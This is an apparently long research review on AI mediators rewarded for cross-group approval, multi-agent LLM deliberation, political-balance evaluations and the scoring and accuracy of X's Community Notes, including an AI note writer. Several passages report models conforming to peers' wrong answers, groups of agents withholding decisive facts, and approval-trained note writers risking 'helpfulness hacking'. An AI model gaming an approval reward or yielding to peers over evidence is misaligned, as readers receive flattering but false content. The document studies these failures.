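Feroz and Kunst come closer to testing cross-group approval in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026). They had a language model rewrite opinion headlines from a liberal news source. Replacing emotive words with milder ones made no difference to conservative readers. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives found these headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them, while liberals did not react against the changes. Reframing of this kind would probably raise a bridging score.

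These outcomes are readers' impressions, though, and a headline can seem more complete without being more complete. Feroz and Kunst cite a study by Baris Schlicht and colleagues in which chatbots often introduced factual errors when they edited news to remove bias.

In the first experiment, six language models simulated conservative readers and predicted clear benefits that real conservatives did not show. In the second, three of the six predicted a backlash among liberals that did not happen. A mediator trained on simulated groups might therefore learn to satisfy the simulated readers but not real people.

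### Measuring political balance

AI developers also test whether their models treat political sides equally. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called Paired Prompts, which covers 60 topic categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). A model receives two requests on the same topic, one from each side. An AI judge then scores whether the two answers are even-handed, whether the model refused either request, and how much it hedged with caveats and opposing arguments, according to *Clash of Languages* (2026).

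Accuracy is not one of the three. Leaving it out may do little harm when the question is about values, such as how much to tax inheritance. But suppose one user asks for the case that vaccines cause autism and another asks for the case that they don't. An accurate model should add many more caveats to the first answer, and a judge looking only for equal treatment could mistake this for bias. A model that argued both sides equally well would seem fairer, but it would wrongly present a settled question as open.

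A model can also seem fair by avoiding any conclusion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore scores helpfulness alongside neutrality. Its scoring guide gives lower marks to answers that have almost no content or that list many points from both sides without assessing them. This should discourage some false balance, since a model has to weigh the evidence, but a clear and helpful assessment can still be wrong.

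*Polistemics* (2026) tests how models report on political parties in Germany and the Netherlands. It scores impartiality as well as qualities related to accuracy, namely faithfulness to sources and appropriate expression of uncertainty. In the standard condition, scores for the German parties were all between 94% and 99%. Some gaps widened when the models had imperfect information. In one such condition, a Qwen model scored 28 percentage points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others. Most of the differences between parties came from faithfulness and the handling of uncertainty, and little came from impartiality, so an evaluation that scored only impartiality would have missed most of them.

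Evaluators could measure false balance directly by testing a model on a mix of political claims that experts have already classified as settled or disputed. They would count how often the model presents a settled claim as disputed, and how often it presents a disputed claim as settled. Both counts are necessary because a model that presented every claim as settled would get a perfect score on the first. Running the test before and after training a mediator for cross-group approval would show whether that training had made false balance more common.

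## Groups of language models that agree on wrong answers

In the experiments described so far, people decided whether to approve what a model had written. In some newer systems, language models do this too. On the public platform *Habermolt*, each user has an AI delegate that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and takes part in deliberations for them. The delegate writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and can propose its own. The platform then picks the winning statement with the same voting method as the Habermas Machine. Users may not know that a deliberation is taking place.

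Delegates tend to write alike. When they worked only from their notes, their opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745, where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic, but that covers only 33 opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Users can correct their delegates, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted opinions through the platform's own agents had ever done so, so users might never notice if their delegates all accepted a false premise.

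Researchers also use groups of models to simulate deliberation, which is much cheaper than bringing people together. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares such a simulation with a real deliberative poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after people had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers used six language models to build agents from real respondents' records. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, but after the simulated discussion, a majority of agents favored stopping construction with all six models. Anyone using these agents to forecast the poll would have predicted the wrong outcome. But whether to build a reactor depends partly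 on values, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents' agreement was mistaken.

### Replaying human groups on a logic puzzle

In the Wason card task, a classic psychology problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

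*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used AI agents to replay 100 human groups' text-chat discussions of this puzzle. Each agent started from the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. It received the cards, the rule and that answer, but not the solution or the other agents' starting answers. If the models had solved the puzzle freely, they would have done much better than people, and the comparison would mostly have measured their skill at logic. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in both ordinary chat mode and reasoning mode.

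In the 45 groups where every human participant had posted a message, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. About a fifth of the people had never posted, and counting their old answers made human agreement look rarer than it was. A second comparison, using the answers people had actually submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps.

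Shao then relabelled the cards with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. The logic stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise the famous answer. A different model, Qwen3-14B, also replayed the original puzzle. These figures cover all 100 groups:

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Share of agreements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, original cards | 11.0% | 13.0% | 46% |
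| Chat mode, original cards | 54.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode, original cards | 84.0% | 12.0% | 88% |
| Qwen3-14B, original cards | 23.7% | 42.0% | 36% |
| Chat mode, relabelled cards | 36.7% | 43.3% | 46% |
| Reasoning mode, relabelled cards | 24.7% | 74.0% | 25% |

In reasoning mode, the agents agreed with one another almost every time, whether the cards were original or relabelled. Their agreement was good evidence of the right answer with the original cards but poor evidence with the relabelled ones, and the rate of agreement did not reflect this difference.

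The relabelled cards may have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Shao notes that the rule sounds less natural with the new words and that the words' ordinary meanings may have influenced the agents' choice. The human groups discussed only the original version, so we don't know how often people would have agreed on a wrong answer with the relabelled cards.

Several checks rule out simpler explanations for the excess agreement. The simulated discussions normally stopped once the agents had settled on an answer, but when Shao made them all run to a fixed length, full agreement was still 87% in chat mode and 100% in reasoning mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in chat mode fell to 31.0%, and only 4.7% of groups agreed on a wrong answer. Agents who reached the same answer separately were therefore right 85% of the time, compared with 63% when they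 could read one another's messages. Discussion roughly doubled the number of right agreements but multiplied the number of wrong ones by almost seven.

These findings come from one puzzle and two models. In a small trial on a question of opinion, the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the 20 students they stood in for. Stronger models also make few mistakes on the puzzle. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) reports a final accuracy of 98.3% for groups of GPT-5 agents on its versions of the puzzle.

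Tak and colleagues got results more favourable to model groups, mostly using smaller models that started from their own answers. Groups of three Qwen3-14B agents ended with an average score better than their best member's starting score in 49.7% of discussions, compared with 18.4% for human groups. But 62.0% of the agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one, compared with 19.6% of people. The agents readily switched answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so their groups could improve a lot on average while often losing a correct answer that one member had at the start.

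### Panels that must agree and panels that vote

Shao's results don't show what happens when a group has to agree. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with panels of judges. The judges read a debate between two AI systems and chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject was true. Some panels then voted, and others discussed the question first.

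The basic AI panel had three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some judges to start from a true general belief about the subject and others to start from a false one. Judges with the true belief had a two-to-one majority in half the panels and judges with the false belief had one in the other half, so panels that followed their majority would be right about half the time.

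Panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% accuracy before discussion to 44.0% after it. The loss came from panels in which most judges started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Perhaps a single judge that won't change its answer has more influence when the panel can't finish without its agreement. Panels that discussed the question without having to agree ended at 50.0%, and panels that voted without discussion ended at 53.8%, or 55.3% when more confident judges had more weight.

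Human panels did best with the same kind of weighted vote, which was right 45.8% of the time before they read the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Most of that improvement can't be due to the weighting, since a simple majority vote of human judges rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, about 3 percentage points below the weighted vote both times. Discussing the question after reading the debate didn't improve people's individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

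The researchers also followed AI judges that were in the minority after the debate, in panels that didn't have to agree. Some panels were uniform, made up of copies of one model. Others were diverse, with judges from five models and different demographic profiles assigned to them.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
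| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though the correct ones had been more confident. In diverse panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often. This difference between uniform and diverse panels is statistically clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the profiles together, so we can't tell which helped. Adding judges made no clear difference to final accuracy in either kind of panel, much as Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem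 predicts for voters who share the same misleading evidence.

### Facts that agents keep to themselves

A group of agents can also go wrong because nobody mentions the decisive fact. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 15 models 65 hidden-profile tasks of the kind psychologists use with people. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that the western route crosses a bridge, but only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

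When each agent had only some of the facts, the agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% and GPT-4.1 agents' accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, although GPT-4.1 was more accurate than people when it had all the facts. Larger groups of agents gained less from discussion. It added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than 1 point with seven, though only a handful of tasks involved groups that large.

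To locate the problem, the researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| How agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarised what had come up | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent gave one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent began by disclosing everything it knew | 93% | 98% |

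Agents could use the facts once they had them, so the failures came from facts not being shared in the discussion. The summarising agent, which worked much like a machine mediator, helped one model far more than the other, perhaps because a summary can't include what nobody has said. The effect of appointing a dissenter also varied by model. One dissenting agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the researchers' own tasks from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share facts more readily.

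### Why models agree too easily

One likely cause is that copies of a model share training data, so they make the same mistakes even without communicating. When Shao hid the messages in reasoning mode, 91% of groups still agreed on an answer to the original puzzle, and that answer was always right. Shao did not repeat this check with the relabelled cards, so we don't know whether those agents misled one another or each made the mistake independently. In the simulated Korean poll, Jang and colleagues had some agents write successive contributions without seeing anyone else's. These agents' final support for the reactors was within 9 percentage points of the support among agents that had debated.

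Using different models may help less than hoped. On *Habermolt*, some users ran their delegates elsewhere, presumably on a variety of models, but those delegates' opinions were as alike as the rest, with a similarity of 0.747. Tak and colleagues found that mixing models improved a group's average score only because it produced more varied first answers, so a group whose models all start with the same answer gains little from the mixture.

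Models also change their answers to match their peers'. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models a question, then gave them a scripted wrong answer and said that several other models had all chosen it. Models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one on 22.8% of general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, 54.8% of hard science questions and 71.0% of open-ended factual questions. Some of the correct answers had been lucky guesses, which a model should give up easily. But conformity was highest where a model couldn't check the answer itself. The share of a budget spent on foreign aid is one such fact, since a model can't work it out by reasoning.

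Other experiments found less deference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers only 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned first. The rate rose to 17.4% when a model learned that its peers were AI assistants like itself, as an AI delegate's peers would always be. Jang and colleagues' agents were less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. That test used a single opposing argument on a policy question, so the pressure to conform may come from a unanimous majority.

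Models in the minority change their answers more often when they are told to agree. In the uniform three-judge panels, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during a free discussion, compared with 53.8% when the panel had to reach a consensus. Telling models to defend their starting answers can reduce agreement. Shao's chat agents reached full agreement in 98.7% of groups without that instruction and in 81.7% with it.

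Simply telling models to stand firm has a drawback, because peers are sometimes right. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions, and those that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them reject more corrections. The strongest instruction from earlier research saved 7.9 percentage points of correct answers on the general-knowledge questions but lost 15.3 points of corrections. Asking models to reason before answering improved both figures in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could work out the answer without the group, but made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect letting models look facts up would help there, but have not tested it.

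## How accurate Community Notes are

Community Notes is the largest working test of cross-group approval as a filter for facts. By October 2026, contributors had written about 3.1 million notes and rated them 235 million times, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which uses X's public data. Raters can look things up, and their ratings decide which notes X's users see. The Habermas Machine always picks a winning statement, but Community Notes can show no note at all, and about nine in ten notes are not shown.

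In the pilot, X showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful. X then adopted its current rule, which requires approval across groups.

### The scoring model

Raters choose between "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" and "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The basic model predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

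rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is this rater's leniency. It is positive for someone who likes most notes.
- f_u is the rater's position on a line between two opposing viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position on the same line. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative if they are on opposite sides.
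- i_n is how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint. This is the note's score.

X's software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without anyone labeling the raters as left-wing or right-wing. It searches for the values that best fit the ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient, so i_u is 0. Two notes each have 16 raters from side A, with f_u = 1, and 4 from side B, with f_u = −1.

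| Note | Average rating in A | Average rating in B | Overall average | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by A only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Liked by both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Only one pair of values fits the first note, since 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0. The second note has a lower overall average but a higher score, because both sides like it equally.

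In this example, i_n is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus μ. That makes it more forgiving than a bridging score equal to the lower of the two approval rates. A note liked by all of A but only 30% of B would have an i_n of 0.45.

To get helpful status, a note currently needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Its status can change for two weeks, after which X usually locks it.

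The real model also pulls scores towards zero, which the example ignores. As Laprevotte explains, every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If equal numbers of raters on both sides give a note an average of 0.75, its score after k ratings is

0.55 × k / (k + 8.97).

The score is 0.38 after 20 ratings and reaches 0.40 after 24. Whether a note passes the threshold therefore depends on both how much people like it and how many have rated it. This protects against a few friendly early ratings, but it also delays good notes. Since late 2025, X has used a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. X also runs variants for newer regions, languages other than English and certain topics.

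Like other approval scores, none of these numbers measures truth.

### Are the notes that X shows accurate?

Allen and colleagues published the best-known check of Community Notes' accuracy in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. The study covered 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, according to Scimex's *Community notes can help counter COVID-19 vax misinformation on X (formerly Twitter)*. The team randomly sampled 205 notes from the year after December 2022, and its reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, as ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports. Given the sample size, the true share of entirely accurate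 notes is probably between 94% and 99%.

This is a very good result for a system run by volunteers, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the filter. Suppose 90% of all the vaccine notes contributors wrote were accurate. The filter would then have raised the odds of accuracy from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1. If 97% were already accurate, the filter would have added nothing. To tell these cases apart, reviewers would also have to check the notes X did not show.

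*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a later audit of health notes, is less favourable. Its AI-based evaluation system differed from contributors on the correctness of 14.0% of the notes they had rated helpful. Two human experts then examined 89 notes that the system had classified as relevant but incorrect. They found three recurring faults: the cited source didn't support the claim, the note distorted the source or presented it selectively, or the note drew too broad a conclusion.

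The two results are compatible if the audits applied different standards. A virologist might accept a note that makes a true claim but cites a page that doesn't support it, while a source-checking system would reject it. The AI system may also have been wrong about some of the notes. Still, the 14% result is a reason not to apply the 97% figure to health notes in general, let alone to notes about wars or elections.

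Wack and Warren's data offer an indirect look at other topics. In early 2026, they collected posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Since Grok judged about half the posts with a clear verdict to be accurate, roughly a fifth of the displayed notes on these posts contradicted its verdict:

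(0.514 × 1.6) ÷ (0.514 × 1.6 + 0.486 × 7.0) ≈ 0.19.

That doesn't mean a fifth of the notes were wrong, because Grok makes mistakes and a true post can mislead by leaving something out. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers matched one another only 59.3% of the time. Experts would learn more by reading the notes that contradict Grok than by counting them.

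Some evidence also suggests why accurate notes do well. Solovev and Pröllochs found that the odds of a rater calling a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if the note linked to an outside source, and that notes linking to heavily biased sources did worse. In the vaccine sample, 93% of notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility. Notes that cite evidence do seem more likely to win approval from both sides, at least when people accept the source.

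### Accurate notes that X does not show

The most widely quoted figure on coverage comes from *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation. It reports that X did not show accurate notes on 74% of a sample of misleading posts about the US elections.

CCDH's researchers searched for notes from January to August 2024 that contained election keywords. They kept the 3,192 posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings in total, then picked 283 in English that they judged misleading. They counted a note as accurate if it explained what was wrong with the post, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. On 209 of the 283 posts, at least one note met this standard but X showed none.

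The 74% is therefore a share of posts, not of accurate notes. It also covers only posts that had attracted many ratings, so it can't be generalized to all election notes. CCDH found a visible note on only 20 posts, which leaves 54 unexplained. If those 54 had no accurate note, and the 20 visible notes were accurate, then 209 of the 229 posts with an accurate note, or 91%, had one that wasn't shown.

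A case from June 2026 shows how the filter can block a correction that is easy to verify. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated news feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, who gained 21,870 votes across the two updates. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. X showed none of the 51 notes that correctly refuted it. Most of those notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed.

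X didn't show the other nine notes either, including eight that defended the false claim. A filter that showed the most popular notes might have displayed some from each side. X's filter left the posts, which had about 25 million views in total, uncorrected.

Notes on divisive topics are generally less likely to appear. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the scoring model to 213 million ratings and sorted some of the notes into topics by keyword. The last column gives the average distance of each topic's notes from the political centre (0).

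| Topic | Notes that X showed | Political division |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

We can't tell from these rates how many accurate notes went unshown, because some of the unshown notes were wrong, redundant or unnecessary. But the filter must be holding back a larger share of accurate notes on immigration than on scams, unless notes about scams are four times as likely to be accurate. Part of the difference could also come from how many ratings each topic attracts.

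The notes that do appear are often about less important subjects. Mahadevan (2024), of the journalism institute Poynter, found that fewer than 6% of the roughly 15,000 notes from the last three days of the 2024 US election campaign reached helpful status. Top-rated notes from those days covered subjects such as whether French has a word for "toes". A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, estimates that about half of helpful notes are about "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle.

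Some notes stay unpublished because they have too few ratings, not because raters disagree. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met the main model's other conditions but had too low a score. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes a different publishing rule that would release such notes sooner. The share of notes that reach helpful status has also broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

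Even successful notes tend to arrive late. Estimates of the average delay range from 15 to 26 hours, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. Most posts get no note. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4% had no note of any kind and only 3.3% displayed one.

X's rules also allow only notes that call a post potentially misleading to appear. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's study were true, but X displayed none of them. The system therefore can't correct someone who doubts a true post.

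### A second kind of disagreement

X's model puts everyone on a single line, which roughly corresponds to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by hiding some ratings from the model and measuring how well it predicted them. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint line, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. So there seem to be two important kinds of disagreement, with little sign of a third.

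They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This reading is provisional. When they estimated raters' positions without using ratings of COVID-19 or Ukraine notes, a second line still helped predict how those raters would judge such notes, but it did not clearly match the line they had labelled institutional trust.

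Notes that draw this kind of disagreement are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from the middle.

A note might correct a vaccine rumour by citing a health agency. People who trust the agency would find the note helpful, whether they are on the left or the right, and people who distrust it wouldn't. The model has only a left-right line, so it can't represent this split and mostly treats the note as less helpful.

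Adding a second line would not by itself get such notes published, since their i_n was also low in the two-line model. X would also have to choose a new rule for publishing notes. It would publish even fewer if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either one. Andreou and Sirivianos did not check which of the notes were accurate, so their results can't show which rule would be better for accuracy.

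### Notes that disappear

Notes can lose their helpful status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by verified users or people with many followers. Notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to disappear.

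Ratings come in 39% faster as soon as a note appears. People who usually agree with its author become more supportive, while people who usually disagree become more negative. The second group gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. But when Chuai and colleagues left out the group's ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of other notes.

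Chuai and colleagues conclude that most of these notes disappeared because of polarised rating, not poor quality. Their evidence is that opponents' ratings also became more negative for notes that cited high-quality sources. But leaving out the most critical raters would raise a bad note's score too, and the system is designed to seek those raters' approval. A note that passes before many opponents have seen it and fails afterwards may never have had cross-group approval. The study measured the quality of the notes' sources, not the accuracy of the notes, so it can't establish how many of the 13,202 were true.

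Some users try to influence which notes are rated helpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that lost its helpful status after a call for people to rate it down. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated such campaigns using notes whose helpfulness they had set in advance. In the simulations, a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

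### Who supplies the ratings and the facts

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings, so the 235 million ratings come from fewer independent judges than one might assume. The most active raters are also more politically polarised, and they return repeatedly to notes on the same people's posts. Whether a note appears will often depend on a few dozen people, and when the researchers reran X's algorithm without some of these very active raters, a different set of notes appeared.

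By Condorcet's reasoning, a few dozen judges offer much less protection against error than a million would. But very active raters may be better at rating notes, and strong political motives don't necessarily make people careless. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which politically motivated contributors flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable drop in quality. Nudo and colleagues show that different notes would appear without the most active raters, but they don't show that those notes would be more accurate.

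Contributors also depend on facts that others have established. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, review several estimates of how often notes cite professional fact-checkers. One study found such links in at least 5% of English notes and 7% of helpful ones. In another, 12% of notes that cited a fact-check were published, compared with 8.3% of all notes. The higher rate might mean that raters trust fact-checkers, or that fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to refute. Stewart and colleagues conclude that direct reliance on fact-checkers is small.

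Counting links probably understates how much notes depend on fact-checkers, since a contributor may learn from a fact-check that a claim is false and then cite the original source. This dependence matters because Meta, one of the fact-checking industry's main funders, ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States in 2025 in favour of community notes. In a survey that Stewart and colleagues cite, 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to publish less as a result, and 8% thought they might close.

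### Silence or false notes?

The evidence so far suggests that Community Notes more often fails to show accurate notes on contested subjects than it shows false ones. This is clearest for vaccines, where specialists found almost all of the displayed notes they sampled to be accurate, but X shows only about one in eleven of the notes that contributors write. The Los Angeles posts fit the same pattern.

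Showing no note does less harm than showing a false one, but it can still mislead readers. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which labels on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. X's users might likewise take a missing note as a sign that a post is true, when it may only mean that raters couldn't agree.

The data can't establish how often X shows false notes outside health, or how the system handles errors that both sides share. Vaccines and election fraud divide people, so notes on those topics are a test of whether each side catches the other's mistakes. If both sides believe the same falsehood, contributors may never write a correction. CCDH's method would miss many such cases because it starts from posts that already have heavily rated notes.

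With a lower threshold, X would show more of the accurate notes on elections and immigration, but nobody has measured how many false notes would also appear. If reviewers checked a random sample of shown and unshown notes on each topic, they could estimate the share of true and false notes above any threshold.

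## AI note writers rewarded for approval across the divide

In June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. The Community Notes team designed it to win approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. It is the closest real case to a machine mediator rewarded for cross-group approval on questions of fact. The team has published how it works and how raters respond to its notes, but not how often the notes are true.

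### Training on predicted ratings

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training note writers on contributors' ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It has three steps:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note.
2. X's scoring formula turns the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score.
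3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its notes earn a higher expected score.

The reward is therefore an expected bridging score. This is the kind of optimisation that Li and colleagues warn could lead to "helpfulness hacking".

They also expect a model trained only on this score to settle quickly on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. To counter this, they suggest rewarding some notes for new styles, framings or research approaches, which would make notes more varied but not necessarily truer. Another suggestion, which bears more directly on accuracy, is to have two AI systems debate each note in front of the raters, with one attacking its sources and logic and the other defending them.

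An earlier experiment tested selection by predicted ratings without the training step. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had a small OpenAI model combine the existing notes on a post into 100 drafts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million ratings, predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each draft, and they selected the draft with the highest expected score. Participants preferred the selected draft to the best existing note 75.2% of the time, and to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time.

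The 75.2% figure applies only to posts where the model had predicted that its draft would do better than the existing notes. The winning drafts all had predicted scores above X's threshold of 0.40, but their average score from real participants was 0.32. Some of that gap may come from the small number of participants, about five per note, which lowers scores under X's formula. The rest could arise because choosing the draft with the highest predicted score tends to favor drafts the model has overrated.

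The system also rejected drafts that contained opinions, biased language or new links. It did not check whether a draft was true or whether its links supported it, although De and colleagues suggest adding the check on links.

### How the Community Writer works

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes themselves, describe how the Community Writer handles a post:

1. A model predicts whether the post will get a helpful note, based on its content, its author's history and how users are engaging with it. In the largest feed of candidate posts, 17% pass.
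2. Two versions of X's Grok model research the post and write up to three drafts each. One of them, CN Grok, has had further training on what people previously found helpful.
3. Another model picks each writer's best draft, judging whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
4. Several filters then predict whether raters will approve the draft. One is a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that reached helpful status and 100 that raters rejected.
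5. If the post contains a picture or video, a further filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. For example, if the draft claims that a photo is old, the source must show exactly the same photo.
6. After submission, a statistical model checks the note's ratings every minute, starting with the third rating. The system deletes notes that are unlikely to reach helpful status.

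Approval guides almost every step. The main exception is the screenshot check, which tests whether the evidence matches the claim. It applies only to posts with pictures or video and can't detect mistakes in the source. The writing models can also decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or they can't find good enough sources. Miller and colleagues don't explain how they trained CN Grok, so it may not follow Li and colleagues' proposal exactly.

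In the largest feed, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks but, after filtering, submitted notes on only 8,981 of them, or about 12%. If the filters had kept the drafts with the highest predicted approval, this would be about as selective as choosing the best of 13. But the drafts are about different posts, so the filters may mostly select for easy subjects rather than pleasing wording. Selecting by subject leaves gaps in coverage but does not necessarily make any note less accurate.

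Deletion could raise or lower accuracy, because it removes both false notes that early raters catch and true notes that they dislike. After three or four ratings, the system deletes a note only if the model's confidence is high.

### Quotas that reward approval

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit per day, based on its recent hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes.

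The main version of this calculation leaves out notes that hardly anyone has rated. The limit rises much faster than the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus unhelpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | about 1 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

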